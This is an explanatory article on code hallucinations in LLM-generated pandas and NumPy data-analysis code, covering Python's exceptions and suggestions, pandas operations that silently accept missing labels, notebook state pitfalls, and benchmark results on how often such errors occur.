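# Nonexistent columns, variables and library calls in data-analysis code written by language models, and the checks that catch them

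## How a language model answers a question about data by writing code

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. People increasingly use such models to answer questions about data, such as which region of a business has the higher average sale. The model can try to answer directly from figures in its prompt (the text it receives), or it can write a short program that other software runs to compute the answer.

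The program is usually written in Python and uses two libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. NumPy does arithmetic on arrays of numbers, and pandas handles tables. A pandas table is called a dataframe and has labelled columns and an index of rows. Code selects a column by its label, so `df['region']` picks out the region column of a dataframe called `df`.

The code a language model writes sometimes refers to things that do not exist, such as a column missing from the table or a function that the library lacks. Researchers call these references hallucinations, though they disagree about how broadly to use the term. Many of them are easy to notice because they stop the program. Noticing them does not guarantee a right answer, because code whose references all exist can still compute the wrong thing.

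### From question to answer

Take a table of five orders:

| order_id | region | rev_usd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | 100 |
| 2 | N | 300 |
| 3 | S | 50 |
| 4 | S | 150 |
| 5 | S | 100 |

The question is which region has the higher average revenue. Region N averages 200 dollars and region S averages 100, so the answer is N.

The prompt contains the question, instructions and the table's schema, which lists the columns and their types, often with some sample values. In this example, the columns are `order_id` (whole number), `region` (text) and `rev_usd` (whole number). *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) uses a prompt template that asks for runnable pandas code with no explanations, and requires the code to store its final value in a variable called `result` and print it. A template in *DataCross* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, also requires the code to use the exact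 column names from the schema and check that a column exists before accessing it. These instructions are only text in the prompt, so the model's output may not follow them.

The model then writes the code. A correct version is short:

```python
result = df['rev_usd'].groupby(df['region']).mean().idxmax()
print(result)
```

The `groupby` call splits the amounts by region, `mean` averages each group, and `idxmax` returns the label of the largest average. The program prints N.

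Suppose the model writes `df['revenue']` instead of `df['rev_usd']`. The mistake is understandable, because the question uses the word "revenue" and many tables have a column with that name. This table doesn't, so Python stops at that expression and the code doesn't return a region.

The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a tool that lets models write and run Python, uses a virtual machine that can hold the user's uploaded files. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a similar setup, in which the user uploads a CSV file and the message only refers to it. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a stricter research system, whose pandas-writing agent runs its code in a separate process with a 60-second limit and read-only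 access to a database.

In the simplest pipeline, whatever the code prints becomes the answer. Some systems first check the output's form. *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that accepts only a dictionary holding exactly one non-empty dataframe, so a bare "N" would fail there even though it is correct. Many systems also let the model retry when its code fails. According to OpenAI, a model can keep rewriting and rerunning failed code "until it succeeds", which means until the code runs, even if its answer is wrong.

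### Why the table may never reach the model

Ye, Du and Wang (2024), in *DataFrame QA*, wrote the pipeline down as two equations:

$$P' = f(S, H, C, Q)$$

$$A' = \text{execute}(P', df)$$

Here $H$ is the list of column headers, $C$ is further information about the columns such as their types, $Q$ is the question, and $S$ is anything else in the prompt, such as which libraries the code may use. The model is the function $f$, which produces the program $P'$. Running $P'$ on the dataframe, $df$, gives the answer $A'$. Since $df$ appears only in the second equation, the model writes the program without having received the data.

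Ye and colleagues chose this design partly to limit the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used per question. With only headers and types in the prompt, the prompt and output together usually stayed below 250 tokens, regardless of the number of rows. Putting the whole table in the prompt took about 28,000 tokens per question in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*. At the GPT-4 Turbo price that Ye and colleagues quoted, one cent per thousand tokens, that input would cost about 28 cents per question.

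The size argument is somewhat weaker now. Most models of that period accepted 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, while the main model that Picariello and colleagues used accepts 262,144, so a 28,000-token table fits easily. The other reasons still hold up better. Putting a table in the prompt shares it with whoever operates the model, which may be unacceptable for medical or customer records. Language models also made mistakes in arithmetic and used long prompts poorly. In *SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark with tables of 1,000 rows, the models receive a Python tool instead of the table, on the grounds that models alone are unreliable even at looking up a cell. The studies it cites for that claim are from 2024, so the claim may understate the reliability of the strongest current models.

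The privacy protection depends on what the code outputs. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an article about agents that use their tools through code, explains that intermediate results stay in the execution environment by default and that the model receives only what the code logs or returns. A single `print(df)` can therefore send the data to the model.

A drawback of working from the schema is that the model must infer what a column contains from its label. Ye and colleagues reported that GPT-4, with one attempt per question, correctly answered 97.2% of 547 questions about 11 tables. This does not show that headers are nearly always enough, because GPT-4 had also generated the questions and the researchers had removed those that the headers alone could not settle. On WikiSQL, a larger set made up mostly of simple lookups, accuracy was 85.5%. The typical failures they list include code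 that picks the wrong column because the labels are ambiguous, and they suggest describing the columns in the prompt.

Later pipelines do roughly that. In Picariello and colleagues' system, one agent previews the first twenty rows and writes a description of each column, which the pipeline merges with data types and sample values. All later prompts use this summary as the authoritative account of the table. Twenty rows would cover all five orders in the example, but only a tiny fraction of a table with a million rows, and a mistake in the description would pass to every program written from it. How much of the table the model sees therefore varies. It may get only the headers, a few values, or twenty rows, while the rest of the data stays in the sandbox.

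### Five kinds of nonexistent name

A name is nonexistent if the code refers to it and it does not exist where the code runs. There are five kinds, and each fits in one line of Python (`np` and `pd` are the customary abbreviations for NumPy and pandas):

| Kind | Line of code | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | `print(avg_revenue)` | No earlier line creates `avg_revenue` |
| Column | `df['revenue'].mean()` | The table has `rev_usd`, not `revenue` |
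| Function or method | `np.linear_regression(X, y)` | NumPy has no such function |
| Argument | `pd.DataFrame(df, columns=df.columns, suffixes=('_d', '_z'))` | `pd.DataFrame` takes no `suffixes` |
| Package | `import numpy_indexed as npi` | The sandbox does not have the package |

A method is a function that belongs to an object, like `mean` in `df['rev_usd'].mean()`. An argument is a value that the code passes to a function, here by name.

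The regression line is an example from Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*. The argument and package lines are model output collected by Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. `suffixes` is a real pandas argument, but it belongs to the function that merges two tables. `numpy_indexed` is a real package, and the import fails only where it isn't installed.

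Whether a name exists therefore depends on where and when the code runs. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* sandbox supplies pandas 2.2.3 and NumPy 2.1.3, and users cannot install other libraries, so the same line may work on an analyst's laptop and fail there. Another line in Miranda-Pena and colleagues' collection calls `tf.Session()`, which was standard in version 1 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow but is no longer available under that name in version 2.

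The schema in the prompt lists every column, so if the model writes `df['revenue']` for a table with no `revenue` column, the code contradicts text the model has just received. The prompt seldom lists NumPy's functions, so the model relies on its training for those names.

### Hallucination or ordinary bug

Many wrong programs use only names that exist. If the model writes `idxmin` instead of `idxmax` in the five-order program, the code runs and prints the wrong answer, S.

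*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) distinguishes errors from hallucinations by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what the code is grounded in. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary is an error, because the algorithm is real and only its implementation is wrong. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because that module does not exist and the import can only be fixed by replacing it. By the same test, `idxmin` is an error and `df['revenue']` is a hallucination.

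The test works less well on variables. If one line creates `avg_revenue` and the next prints `avg_revenues`, the second name is undefined, and correcting it changes what the code refers to. Most programmers would call this a typo. Counting it as a hallucination is consistent with the test, but groups a one-letter mistake with an invented library.

Dasu and colleagues discuss another boundary case, in which the code calls a real function that is wrong for the purpose. They count this as an error if the function could meet the requirement under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks. Suppose the program for the five orders used `median` where it should use `mean`. This would be an error, because "average" can loosely mean the median. If the model added a comment stating that `median` returns the arithmetic mean, the same code would count as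 a hallucination. Their definition covers false claims as well as missing names, so code containing some hallucinations runs without raising an exception.

An older and much wider definition comes from Tian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CodeHalu*. For them a code hallucination is any generated code that looks plausible but does not execute as expected or does not meet the requirements. Errors that halt the program are a subset of hallucinations. They sort the failures into four categories:

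- Mapping: the code mishandles data types, or it accesses list positions or dictionary keys that do not exist.
- Naming: the code refers to undefined variables, nonexistent attributes of objects, or modules that it cannot import.
- Resource: the code runs out of memory, overflows a number or exceeds a limit on repetition.
- Logic: the code computes the wrong result or degenerates into repetition and gibberish.

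Under this scheme, the `idxmin` program is a logic hallucination. The `df['revenue']` program is presumably a mapping hallucination, since pandas looks up a column label much as Python looks up a dictionary key.

How much does the choice matter? Tian and colleagues tested 17 models on 8,883 samples of programming puzzles and published the rates by category along with the number of samples in each, which is enough for a recount under narrower definitions:

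| What counts as a hallucination | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| All four categories | 33.0% | 41.0% |
| Naming, plus missing positions and keys | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Naming only | 4.2% | 1.4% |

The recount assumes that each failure is of the type under which the benchmark classifies its sample. The rates themselves mean little for present-day data analysis, because the models are old and the benchmark deliberately collects tasks on which models often fail. The important comparison is down the columns, which show the same programs counted under different definitions of hallucination. From the widest definition to the narrowest, GPT-4's rate falls by a factor of eight and Claude 3 Haiku's by a factor of almost thirty. Claude 3 Haiku hallucinates more than GPT-4 on the widest definition but a third as often on the narrowest.

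Other authors have not settled what counts as a hallucination in code. Gao and colleagues define hallucination by its reliance on "fabricated, non-existent, or context-unsupported elements" and distinguish it from ordinary mistakes, but their examples include a program that uses bubble sort, a real algorithm, when the user asked for merge sort. A classification in *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) also includes security weaknesses and needlessly complex code, so a program could return the right answer and still count as a hallucination. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) acknowledges that some of the bugs it classifies as hallucinations would traditionally be functional bugs.

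Miranda-Pena and colleagues define hallucination strictly, as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. In one test, they ran Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems. Of the programs it wrote, 65.8% were wrong, 29.9% did not run, and 6.7% contained what they call an imaginary feature. CodeHalu's definition would put the hallucination rate near 65.8%, while theirs puts it at 6.7%. Their figure also omits some nonexistent names, because they identify imaginary features by four types of exception (the error objects that Python raises when it cannot carry out an instruction), and neither a missing column nor an undefined variable raises any of the four. A program that failed on `df['revenue']` because the column did not exist would count toward the 29.9% but not the 6.7%.

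## What Python, pandas and NumPy do when a name does not exist

When Python reaches a name that does not exist, it raises an exception, and the program stops there unless the code catches the exception itself. An exception has a type and usually a message. The type depends on where the lookup failed:

| Line of code | Exception | Message |
|---|---|---|
| `print(avg_revenue)` | `NameError` | `name 'avg_revenue' is not defined` |
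| `df['revenue'].mean()` | `KeyError` | `'revenue'` |
| `df.revenue.mean()` | `AttributeError` | `'DataFrame' object has no attribute 'revenue'` |
| `np.linear_regression(X, y)` | `AttributeError` | `module 'numpy' has no attribute 'linear_regression'` |
| `pd.DataFrame(df, suffixes=('_d', '_z'))` | `TypeError` | `DataFrame.__init__() got an unexpected keyword argument 'suffixes'` |
| `import numpy_indexed as npi` | `ModuleNotFoundError` | `No module named 'numpy_indexed'` |

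Python looks for a name that stands alone, like `avg_revenue`, among the variables of the current function, then those at the top level of the program, then built-in functions such as `print`. If nothing matches, it raises a `NameError`. A name after a dot is an attribute of whatever stands before the dot, so for `np.linear_regression` Python searches the NumPy module. If a label is in square brackets after a table's name, Python passes it to pandas, which searches the table's columns and raises a `KeyError` if none matches. Python's *Built-in Exceptions* groups `KeyError` with `IndexError`, the exception for a position beyond the end of a list.

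`import numpy_indexed` raises a `ModuleNotFoundError` if the package isn't installed, while `from numpy import linear_regression` raises a plain `ImportError` because NumPy has no such function. `ModuleNotFoundError` is a subclass of `ImportError`, so code that catches `ImportError` catches both.

The table has two rows for the same missing column because pandas also lets code access a column with a dot, as in `df.rev_usd`, which raises an `AttributeError` instead of a `KeyError` when the column doesn't exist. Counting only `KeyError`s therefore misses some of these errors.

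An exception is also an unreliable sign that a name doesn't exist. Adding a number to a piece of text raises a `TypeError`, just as an unknown argument does. According to the NumPy 2.0.0 release notes, a package with compiled parts built for NumPy 1 can raise an `ImportError` under NumPy 2, even though the package is installed and the code spells its name correctly. A failed column lookup can also raise an error that doesn't mention columns. With the argument `inplace=True`, the pandas method `rename` changes the table directly and returns `None`, Python's empty value. If the model writes `df = df.rename(columns={'rev_usd': 'revenue'}, inplace=True)`, `df` becomes `None`, and the next `df['revenue']` raises a `TypeError`.

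### Lookup happens only when a line runs

Python parses a whole program before running any of it, so a missing bracket stops the program before the first line. It makes no such check of names. It looks up each name when it executes the expression that contains it, and it never looks up names in code that does not execute. Here is the region program with a precaution against missing averages:

```python
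avg = df['rev_usd'].groupby(df['region']).mean()
if avg.isna().any():
    avg = avg.fillna(df['revenue'].median())
print(avg.idxmax())
```

All five orders have an amount, so no average is missing. Python skips the indented line and the program prints N, which is correct. The reference to `revenue` would raise a `KeyError` only on a table where some region had no amounts. A nonexistent name inside a function that the program defines but never calls also raises no error. A successful run shows only that the names on the executed lines exist for this table.

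Python also stops at the first failure. In `df['revenue'].groupby(df['area'])` both columns are missing, but Python evaluates `df['revenue']` first, so the exception includes only that name. After someone corrects it, the next run fails on `area`. Selecting columns with a list reports all the missing ones together. For example, `df[['region', 'revenue', 'area']]` raises a single `KeyError` with the message `['revenue', 'area'] not in index`.

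### What the message contains

The `KeyError` for a missing column gives the label the code used but does not list the table's columns, so the person or model repairing the code has to find `rev_usd` in the schema or look at the table again.

How much of the error reaches the model depends on how the surrounding software captures it. The simplest way is `str(e)`, which returns the message of an exception `e` without its type. For the missing column, this returns only the quoted name, `'revenue'`, with no sign that an error occurred or that it came from a column lookup.

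The fuller alternative is the traceback, which Python normally displays when an exception stops a program. It lists the calls that led to the failure, with line numbers, and ends with the exception's type and message. `traceback.format_exc()` returns it as text. The traceback for a missing column is long because pandas catches one `KeyError` inside its own index code and raises another from it, and Python shows the calls behind both. A pipeline that keeps only the first few lines to save tokens can therefore cut off the missing column's label.

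Python's *traceback* documentation describes an option, `capture_locals=True`, that would supply the missing column list. It adds the values of local variables to the traceback. For `df`, the value is a printed preview of the table, which includes the column labels and some of the rows, or all of the rows for a table of five orders. A pipeline that hides the data from the model for privacy can't use this option without changes.

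NumPy gives more helpful error messages for names it has removed. Under version 2, `np.float_` raises an `AttributeError` that gives the replacement, `np.float64`. The release notes list dozens of removed names, most with replacements, though a few, such as `np.sctypes`, have none. According to the release notes, most breaking changes come with clear error messages. An invented function like `np.linear_regression` gets only the standard message in the table above.

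### Where the "Did you mean" suggestions go

Since version 3.10, Python has also offered suggestions of its own. If a program creates `avg_revenue` and then prints `avg_revenues`, the display ends like this:

```
NameError: name 'avg_revenues' is not defined. Did you mean: 'avg_revenue'?
```

According to the release notes for Python 3.10 (Python, 2021), the function that displays an error adds the suggestion for a variable or attribute. The exception itself doesn't contain the suggestion, so it can be missing when other software displays the error. The notes give IPython, which runs the Python code in most Jupyter notebooks, as a common case. A contributor to Python's bug tracker inspected an `AttributeError` object and found that the suggestion wasn't in it.

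Even the traceback module lacked the suggestions at first, as ambv, in *Provide NameError/AttributeError suggestions in traceback.py*, reported. Newer versions of the module have them. In the copy of its source code that Chromium, Google's browser project, keeps, the module works out the suggestion while it prepares the traceback and adds it to its own copy of the message. The exception stays as it was. A program that passes on only the exception's text does therefore lose most suggestions, though the details depend on the kind of name and on the function that produces the text:

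| Failed reference | `str(e)` | `format_exception_only(e)` | `format_exc()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable, `avg_revenues` | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Attribute, `df.revusd` | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Argument, `df.groupby('region', sorted=False)` | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Column in brackets, `df['revusd']` | Never made | Never made | Never made |

The middle function returns the type and message without the list of calls. It omits the suggestion for a variable because Python needs the traceback to find which variables existed when the code failed. Python can still suggest an attribute because an `AttributeError` holds a reference to the object.

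Invalid keyword arguments behave differently because Galindo Salgado (2023), in *Improve error message for function calls with bad keyword arguments*, put the suggestion in the `TypeError` message. The change was released in Python 3.13, according to the guide *Python 3.13*. It covered only functions written in Python. A participant in the forum thread *Provide suggestions for invalid keyword arguments* pointed out that the string method `split`, which is written in C, still gave no suggestion.

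The last row matters most for data analysis. The module doesn't make suggestions for `KeyError`, so `df['revusd']` produces no suggestion, while `df.revusd` produces the suggestion `rev_usd` because pandas includes column labels in a dataframe's list of attributes.

Even with a dot, Python bases its suggestions only on spelling. The module rejects any candidate that would require changing more than about a third of the characters involved. Turning `revenue` into `rev_usd` takes four changes, and the limit for two seven-character names is two, so `df.revenue` produces no suggestion, although a person would see the connection. The mechanism catches typing errors, but a model that guesses a plausible column name has usually made a different kind of mistake.

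Python 3.12 added the hint "Did you forget to import" to the `NameError` raised when code uses a module without importing it. Real Python's *Python 3.12 Preview* explains that the hint works only for modules in the standard library, which comes with Python. Code that uses `np` without importing NumPy gets the `NameError` without the hint.

### pandas operations that accept a missing label

Some pandas operations do not raise an exception when a label is missing. On the five-order table, which has no `revenue` column, they behave as follows:

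| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| `df.rename(columns={'revenue': 'amount'})` | The same columns as before |
| `df.reindex(columns=['region', 'revenue'])` | `region`, and a `revenue` column of missing values |
| `df.filter(items=['region', 'revenue'])` | `region` only |
| `df.drop(columns='revenue', errors='ignore')` | The same columns as before |
| `df['revusd'] = df['rev_usd']` | A new fourth column, `revusd` |
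| `df.revenue = df['rev_usd']` | No new column, and a warning |

This tolerance helps an analyst who runs one script over many files with slightly different columns. In generated code, it can let a wrong guess about a column go unnoticed.

According to the pandas documentation, `rename` does not raise an error for labels missing from the table unless the code passes `errors='raise'`. The method also renames row labels rather than columns unless the code specifies `columns`. If no row is labelled `rev_usd`, `df.rename({'rev_usd': 'revenue'})` returns the table unchanged, even when a column has that name. If a later line uses `df['revenue']`, the `KeyError` appears there rather than at the rename.

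The pandas documentation for `filter` states only that the method keeps the labels in `items`. An older pandas page adds that the items "must not all be present", meaning that they do not all have to be present. If none of them is present, the result is a table with no columns.

The method `reindex` rearranges a table to match a given list of labels, and according to the pandas documentation it fills any position that had no previous value with NaN, the marker for a missing number. Suppose the question is which region has the higher total revenue, and the model uses `reindex` to pick out two columns:

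```python
t = df.reindex(columns=['region', 'revenue'])
print(t)
print(t.groupby('region')['revenue'].sum())
```

The program runs and prints:

```
  region  revenue
0      N      NaN
1      N      NaN
2      S      NaN
3      S      NaN
4      S      NaN
region
N    0.0
S    0.0
Name: revenue, dtype: float64
```

`sum` skips missing values and returns zero when no values remain, so the second output shows zero sales for both regions instead of missing data. The true totals are 400 dollars for N and 300 for S. If the program printed only `sum().idxmax()`, the result would be N, because `idxmax` returns the first label in a tie. N happens to be the right answer, so comparing the result with a known correct answer would not reveal the problem either.

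Assignment is more dangerous, because creating a column and changing one look identical in pandas. Suppose the customer returned order 2, and the question asks for the average per region with that order's revenue set to zero. The model computes the corrected amounts and misspells the column when it stores them:

```python
df['revusd'] = df['rev_usd'].where(df['order_id'] != 2, 0)
print(df['rev_usd'].groupby(df['region']).mean())
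```

The output is:

```
region
N    200.0
S    100.0
Name: rev_usd, dtype: float64
```

The corrected amounts are in a new column, `revusd`, which the later code never uses. If they were in the intended column, region N would average 50 dollars and S would have the higher average. Python raises no error because assigning to a column doesn't require the label to exist already.

The pandas user guide explains that when a dataframe has no column `two`, `df.two = [4, 5, 6]` creates an ordinary Python attribute instead of a column, and pandas shows a `UserWarning`. The forum thread *Warning when adding containers as attributes of dataframes?* quotes the warning that pandas "doesn't allow columns to be created via a new attribute name". The warning does not stop the program, and Python normally writes it to the error stream, so a pipeline that reads only the printed output misses it. After `df.net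 = df['rev_usd'] * 0.9`, for example, the expression `df.net.mean()` returns 126, but `df['net']` raises a `KeyError` because no column was created.

### Names that turn out to mean something else

A lookup can also succeed but return the wrong value. Dataframes have several hundred built-in attributes, which take priority over column labels when code uses a dot. Suppose the orders table had a fourth column, `size`, for the number of units in each order. `df.size` would return 20, the number of cells in a table of five rows and four columns, instead of that column. A program that computes the price per unit as `df['rev_usd'] / df.size` would divide every amount by 20 and finish without an error.

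Using `df.count` to read a column labelled `count` is an easier mistake to notice, because `df.count` is a method and dividing by a method raises a `TypeError`. Printing it raises no error, but the output is a description of the method instead of the column. Square brackets still work when names clash, according to the pandas user guide, so `df['size']` and `df['count']` return the columns.

A wrong variable name can similarly match one of Python's built-in functions. If the code stores a result in `total` and then prints `sum`, Python finds no variable called `sum`, so it uses the built-in function and prints `<built-in function sum>`. A stricter output check that requires a number would catch this mistake.

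The last trap occurs in sessions that run several pieces of code in turn, such as notebooks. A notebook user runs code in pieces called cells, which all share one set of variables, so each cell can use whatever the cells run before it created. Python's documentation of the traceback module has a small example of how this works, in which a loop reads some code, runs it with a dictionary that holds the variables, and uses the same dictionary for the next piece.

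Suppose a first question asks for the average of all orders, and the model's code stores 140 in `avg`. A second question asks for the average in region S only:

```python
avg_s = df.loc[df['region'] == 'S', 'rev_usd'].mean()
print(avg)
```

In a fresh session, the program raises a `NameError` because it creates `avg_s` but tries to print `avg`. In the shared session, `avg` already exists, so the program prints 140 instead of the correct answer, 100. Deleting the cell that defined `avg` doesn't help, since the variable stays in memory until someone removes it or restarts the session.

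Columns persist in the same way. If an earlier cell ran `df['revenue'] = df['rev_usd']`, every later use of `df['revenue']` works until the user restarts the session and reloads the file. Failed programs also leave variables and columns behind, because the lines before the exception have already run. A second attempt may then succeed only because it uses variables from the first. Running each program in a new process with a freshly loaded table avoids this, but it means loading the data every time.

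## Columns and variables that are not in the data

A model that writes `df['revenue']` when the column is called `rev_usd` has taken the name from the question instead of the schema. Other wrong names arise within the program, when an earlier line renames a column and later code uses the old name, or when the code stores a result under one name and looks it up under another. Listing the table's columns in the prompt helps with the first kind of error but much less with the second.

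### Names guessed from the question

One of the tables that Ye and colleagues used describes abalone, a kind of shellfish. It has a column `Rings` for the number of rings in the shell, which indicates the animal's age, but no column `Age`. For a question about the most common age, a model wrote:

```python
result = df['Age'].mode()
```

The expected code used `df['Rings']`. The prompt listed every column, so the model could have avoided writing `Age`. But to find the right column, it also had to connect rings with age, and a `KeyError` doesn't provide that information.

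If the prompt omits the column names, the model has to guess them. *Conversational Challenges in AI-Powered Data Science* (Chopra, Singha and colleagues, 2023) observed 14 professional data scientists working on tasks with ChatGPT, which ran in a browser and had no access to their notebooks. ChatGPT made up names for the dataframe and its columns unless the participants supplied the real ones. The study counted 16 cases in which a participant corrected column names by hand.

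Some of ChatGPT's code also created a table of made-up rows. For the five orders, such code might look like this:

```python
df = pd.DataFrame({'region': ['N', 'S'], 'revenue': [180, 250]})
print(df.groupby('region')['revenue'].mean().idxmax())
```

Every name exists, and the program prints S, which is unrelated to the real orders. Two participants in the study accidentally ran code like this and overwrote their own `df`. They noticed and reran their notebooks, but an automatic pipeline that checks only for exceptions would accept the answer.

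A more recent measurement also comes from prompts without a schema. Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of 300 data-processing tasks, such as reading a file, filtering it and exporting the result. A task counted as solved only if the model's programs passed in all three runs, and 98 tasks failed. Harikumar attributes about 20% of the failures, or roughly 20 tasks, to columns that GPT-4.1 wrongly expected. The example in the paper is an error message about a missing `OrderID` column, which code like this would produce:

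```python
if 'OrderID' not in df.columns:
    raise ValueError('Expected column: OrderID')
```

The check stops the program even if no later line needs `OrderID`. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed on 113 tasks, similarly wrote code that raised exceptions on the actual data when a task asked for schema validation. Checking that a column exists before using it is sensible only if the name comes from the real table.

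### Near misses in case, spacing and spelling

pandas compares labels exactly, so each of these lines raises a `KeyError` on the orders table:

```python
df['Rev_USD']    # capital letters
df['rev usd']    # a space instead of the underscore
df['rev_usd ']   # an extra space at the end
```

An odd column name can also come from the file itself. If the first line of a CSV file is `order_id, region, rev_usd`, with spaces after the commas, pandas keeps those spaces by default. The last column's label is then `' rev_usd'`, so `df['rev_usd']` fails. A printed preview of the table hides the space because pandas pads the columns to line them up. `list(df.columns)` shows the space because it puts each label in quotes, so it is a safer source for the schema in a prompt.

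Ye and colleagues did not count near misses in column labels, but they did measure a similar mistake in cell values. They converted all text in the WikiSQL tables to lowercase and told the models so in the prompt. CodeLlama, a family of open models for code, often capitalized names anyway:

```python
df[df['Player']=='Terrence Ross']['Nationality'].values[0]
```

No row matches `'Terrence Ross'`, so the selection is empty, and taking its first element raises an `IndexError`. The same mistake in a counting question raised no exception; the program looked for `'Jalen Rose'` and returned 0 teams, when the correct answer was 1.

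CodeLlama made 175 such errors with 7 billion parameters, 2,368 with 13 billion and 1,175 with 34 billion, or about 1%, 15% and 7% of the 15,878 test questions. The researchers suggest that the models' training data, where names normally have capitals, outweighed the instruction. If so, a model might also write `Region` for a column labelled `region`, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Columns that earlier code renamed, dropped or grouped

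A rename makes the old label invalid on every later line:

```python
df = df.rename(columns={'rev_usd': 'revenue'})
print(df['rev_usd'].mean())
```

The second line raises a `KeyError`, even though `rev_usd` is in the prompt's schema and the code spells it correctly. Dropping a column has the same effect. Grouping is harder to follow, because it changes the structure of the table:

```python
totals = df.groupby('region').agg({'rev_usd': ['sum', 'mean']})
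print(totals)
```

```
       rev_usd       
           sum   mean
region               
N          400  200.0
S          300  100.0
```

In the new table, `region` is the index, not a column, so `totals['region']` raises a `KeyError`. The two remaining columns have two-part labels, so the mean is at `totals[('rev_usd', 'mean')]` and the plausible `totals['rev_usd_mean']` fails. When a model writes the whole program in one go, its input doesn't include this table, so it has to infer the new labels from the code.

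*Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARCADE, a benchmark of 1,082 pandas problems set in notebooks. The researchers wrote 660 of the problems from scratch so that models could not have seen the answers in training. On those 660, about 35% of the wrong programs from PaChiNCo, a model they had trained for notebooks, failed to run. The main exceptions were `KeyError` and `AttributeError`, which the researchers attributed to missing columns or index entries. More than half of these errors came from calls such as `groupby` that produce tables with a complex structure.

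The prompts described the tables the notebook had loaded but not the tables later code derived from them. Yin and colleagues limited the notebook context to 900 tokens, which left little room for more. Current models accept far longer prompts, so the missing descriptions would now fit, but software still has to run the earlier code to collect them.

Code can also lose track of a change when it works with two tables. In machine learning, a program usually fits a predictive model on one table, the training data, and then applies it to another, the test data. Luo, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *AssistedDS*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini write complete programs for five competitions from Kaggle, a data-science website. One competition was about predicting bicycle rentals, and notebooks included in the prompt advised dropping the columns `casual` and `registered`. Reduced to its essentials,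 the failing code did this:

```python
X = train.drop(columns=['casual', 'registered', 'count'])
model.fit(X, train['count'])
model.predict(test)
```

The test table still had `casual` and `registered`, so the last line raised a `ValueError` for feature names "unseen at fit time". This mistake caused 107 failures, or 47.5% of the roughly 225 in that competition.

The mistake behind that figure is that the test table has two columns too many. The program refers to no missing column, so the figure is not a rate of invented columns, and a check that compares the column names in the code with the schema would find nothing wrong. The figure also comes from a single competition whose prompts recommended the drop, so it is weak evidence of how often the mistake occurs elsewhere.

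### Output columns with an unexpected name

When code computes something new, it also has to name it, and a later step may expect a different name:

```python
counts = df.groupby('region').size().reset_index(name='num_orders')
print(counts.sort_values('count'))
```

The second line raises a `KeyError` because the number of orders is in `num_orders`. If the code lets pandas name the columns, the names can depend on the pandas version. `df['region'].value_counts().reset_index()` produces columns `region` and `count` in pandas 2, but in pandas 1 it produced `index` and `region`, with the counts in `region`. Code written for one version can fail under the other, or use counts as region names.

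The later step may also be a person's spreadsheet or a checking program. In Harikumar's tests, mismatched column names caused about 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures, more than any other problem. GPT-4.1 labelled a column of counts `occurrences`, `frequency`, `total` or `num_rows`, but the checker accepted only `count`, so a column could fail even if its numbers were right.

An analyst reading the table would probably accept `total`, but a program that loads the file and looks up `count` would stop. The benchmark's strictness about names also favours Harikumar's system, which is itself called PlanCompiler. In that system, a model chooses steps from a fixed list of 25, and ordinary software assembles the program from prewritten code. The built-in counting step always names its output `count`, as the checker requires.

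The system still failed on 22 of the 300 tasks. In 13 of those, the model wrote a database query instead of using the counting step. The query's result column was named `COUNT(*)`, so the output had no `count` column. The system checks that the model has supplied every required setting, but it does not check whether the columns named in a query or filter exist.

### Variables with two names

Variables go wrong in much the same way. A long program may store a table under one name and use another several steps later:

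```python
by_region = df.groupby('region')['rev_usd'].sum()
# several steps later
print(region_totals.idxmax())
```

The last line raises a `NameError`. Harikumar attributes about 8% of GPT-4.1's failures to inconsistent variable names between steps, and notes that some of these failures raise no exception. This can happen when the code uses the wrong variable but that variable exists. For example, the code might filter the orders into a new table, `kept`, but then average the original `df`.

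PlanCompiler prevents mismatched variable names by having software, rather than the model, choose them. The software that assembles the program names each result after the step that produced it, such as `out_csv_parser`, and passes it to the next step. This approach limits flexibility, since the version Harikumar tested can only run steps in a single chain and cannot use the same step twice.

In notebooks, the prompt may omit the code that defines a variable. Yin and colleagues varied the number of earlier cells in the prompt and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 30 attempts was correct. PaChiNCo solved 17% of the new problems with only the request and the schema, and 36% with three cells of context, including the request. With the shortest context, most failures were references to variables that the prompt did not cover. Longer context greatly reduced `NameError`s. It also reduced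 `KeyError`s, because earlier code often shows which columns a table has.

### How often agents now choose the wrong data

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which can run queries and code many times before answering. Each of the benchmark's 104 questions needs data from at least two databases. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly in a single attempt.

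The researchers defined several kinds of failure and had another model, GPT-5, label 196 failed attempts. Among the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the shares were:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Right plan and data, faulty implementation | 57% |
| Wrong plan for the computation | 31% |
| Wrong choice of data | 11% |
| No real attempt | 1% |

A typical faulty implementation searched patient records for the text `MALE`, which also matches `FEMALE`. Agents that chose the wrong data chose sources that exist. For example, one agent looked for a book's language in the `description` column when it was in `details`.

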